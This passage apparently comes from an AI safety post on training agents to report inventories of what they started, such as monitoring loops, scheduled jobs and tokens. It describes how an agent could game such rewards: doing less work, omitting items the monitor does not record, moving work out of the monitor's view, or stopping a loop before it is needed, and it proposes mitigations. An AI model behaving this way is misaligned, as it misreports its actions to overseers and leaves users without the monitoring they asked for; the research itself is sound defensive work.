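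Even with a reliable record, an agent could score well by starting fewer things. A short inventory is easier to get right, so the agent might check the site once on Monday instead of setting up a monitoring loop. Starting less is good when it means not creating a token the task doesn't need, but here it would leave the user without monitoring. Developers could prevent this by applying the reward only to the inventory and not to the agent's earlier actions, as OpenAI does with confessions, or by asking for inventories of recorded runs, where the actions are already fixed. But then the reward would no longer encourage the agent to keep notes during the task on what it has started. If the reward does cover the agent's actions, the developer also has to check that the task was done.

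The agent could also learn what the monitor records. If the record contains only eight of ten items, an agent that truthfully lists all ten scores 0.89, while one that leaves out the two unrecorded items scores 1. Training would therefore teach the agent to leave those items out, and perhaps to do more of its work where the monitor doesn't record it. Developers could investigate unmatched items before scoring them, and keep one kind of monitoring out of training and use it to test the finished model.

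A reward for inventories also wouldn't teach the agent to clean up. Ash could describe the danger of its monitoring scripts but left them running. If an agent were instead rewarded for leaving as little as possible behind, it could earn the reward by stopping the loop on Monday evening, before the demo on Thursday. A better test would check that the loop is still running on Wednesday and that the loop, the scheduled job and the token are all gone after the demo. The test environment would have to run for several days or use a simulated clock, and someone would have to decide beforehand what the user wants to keep.
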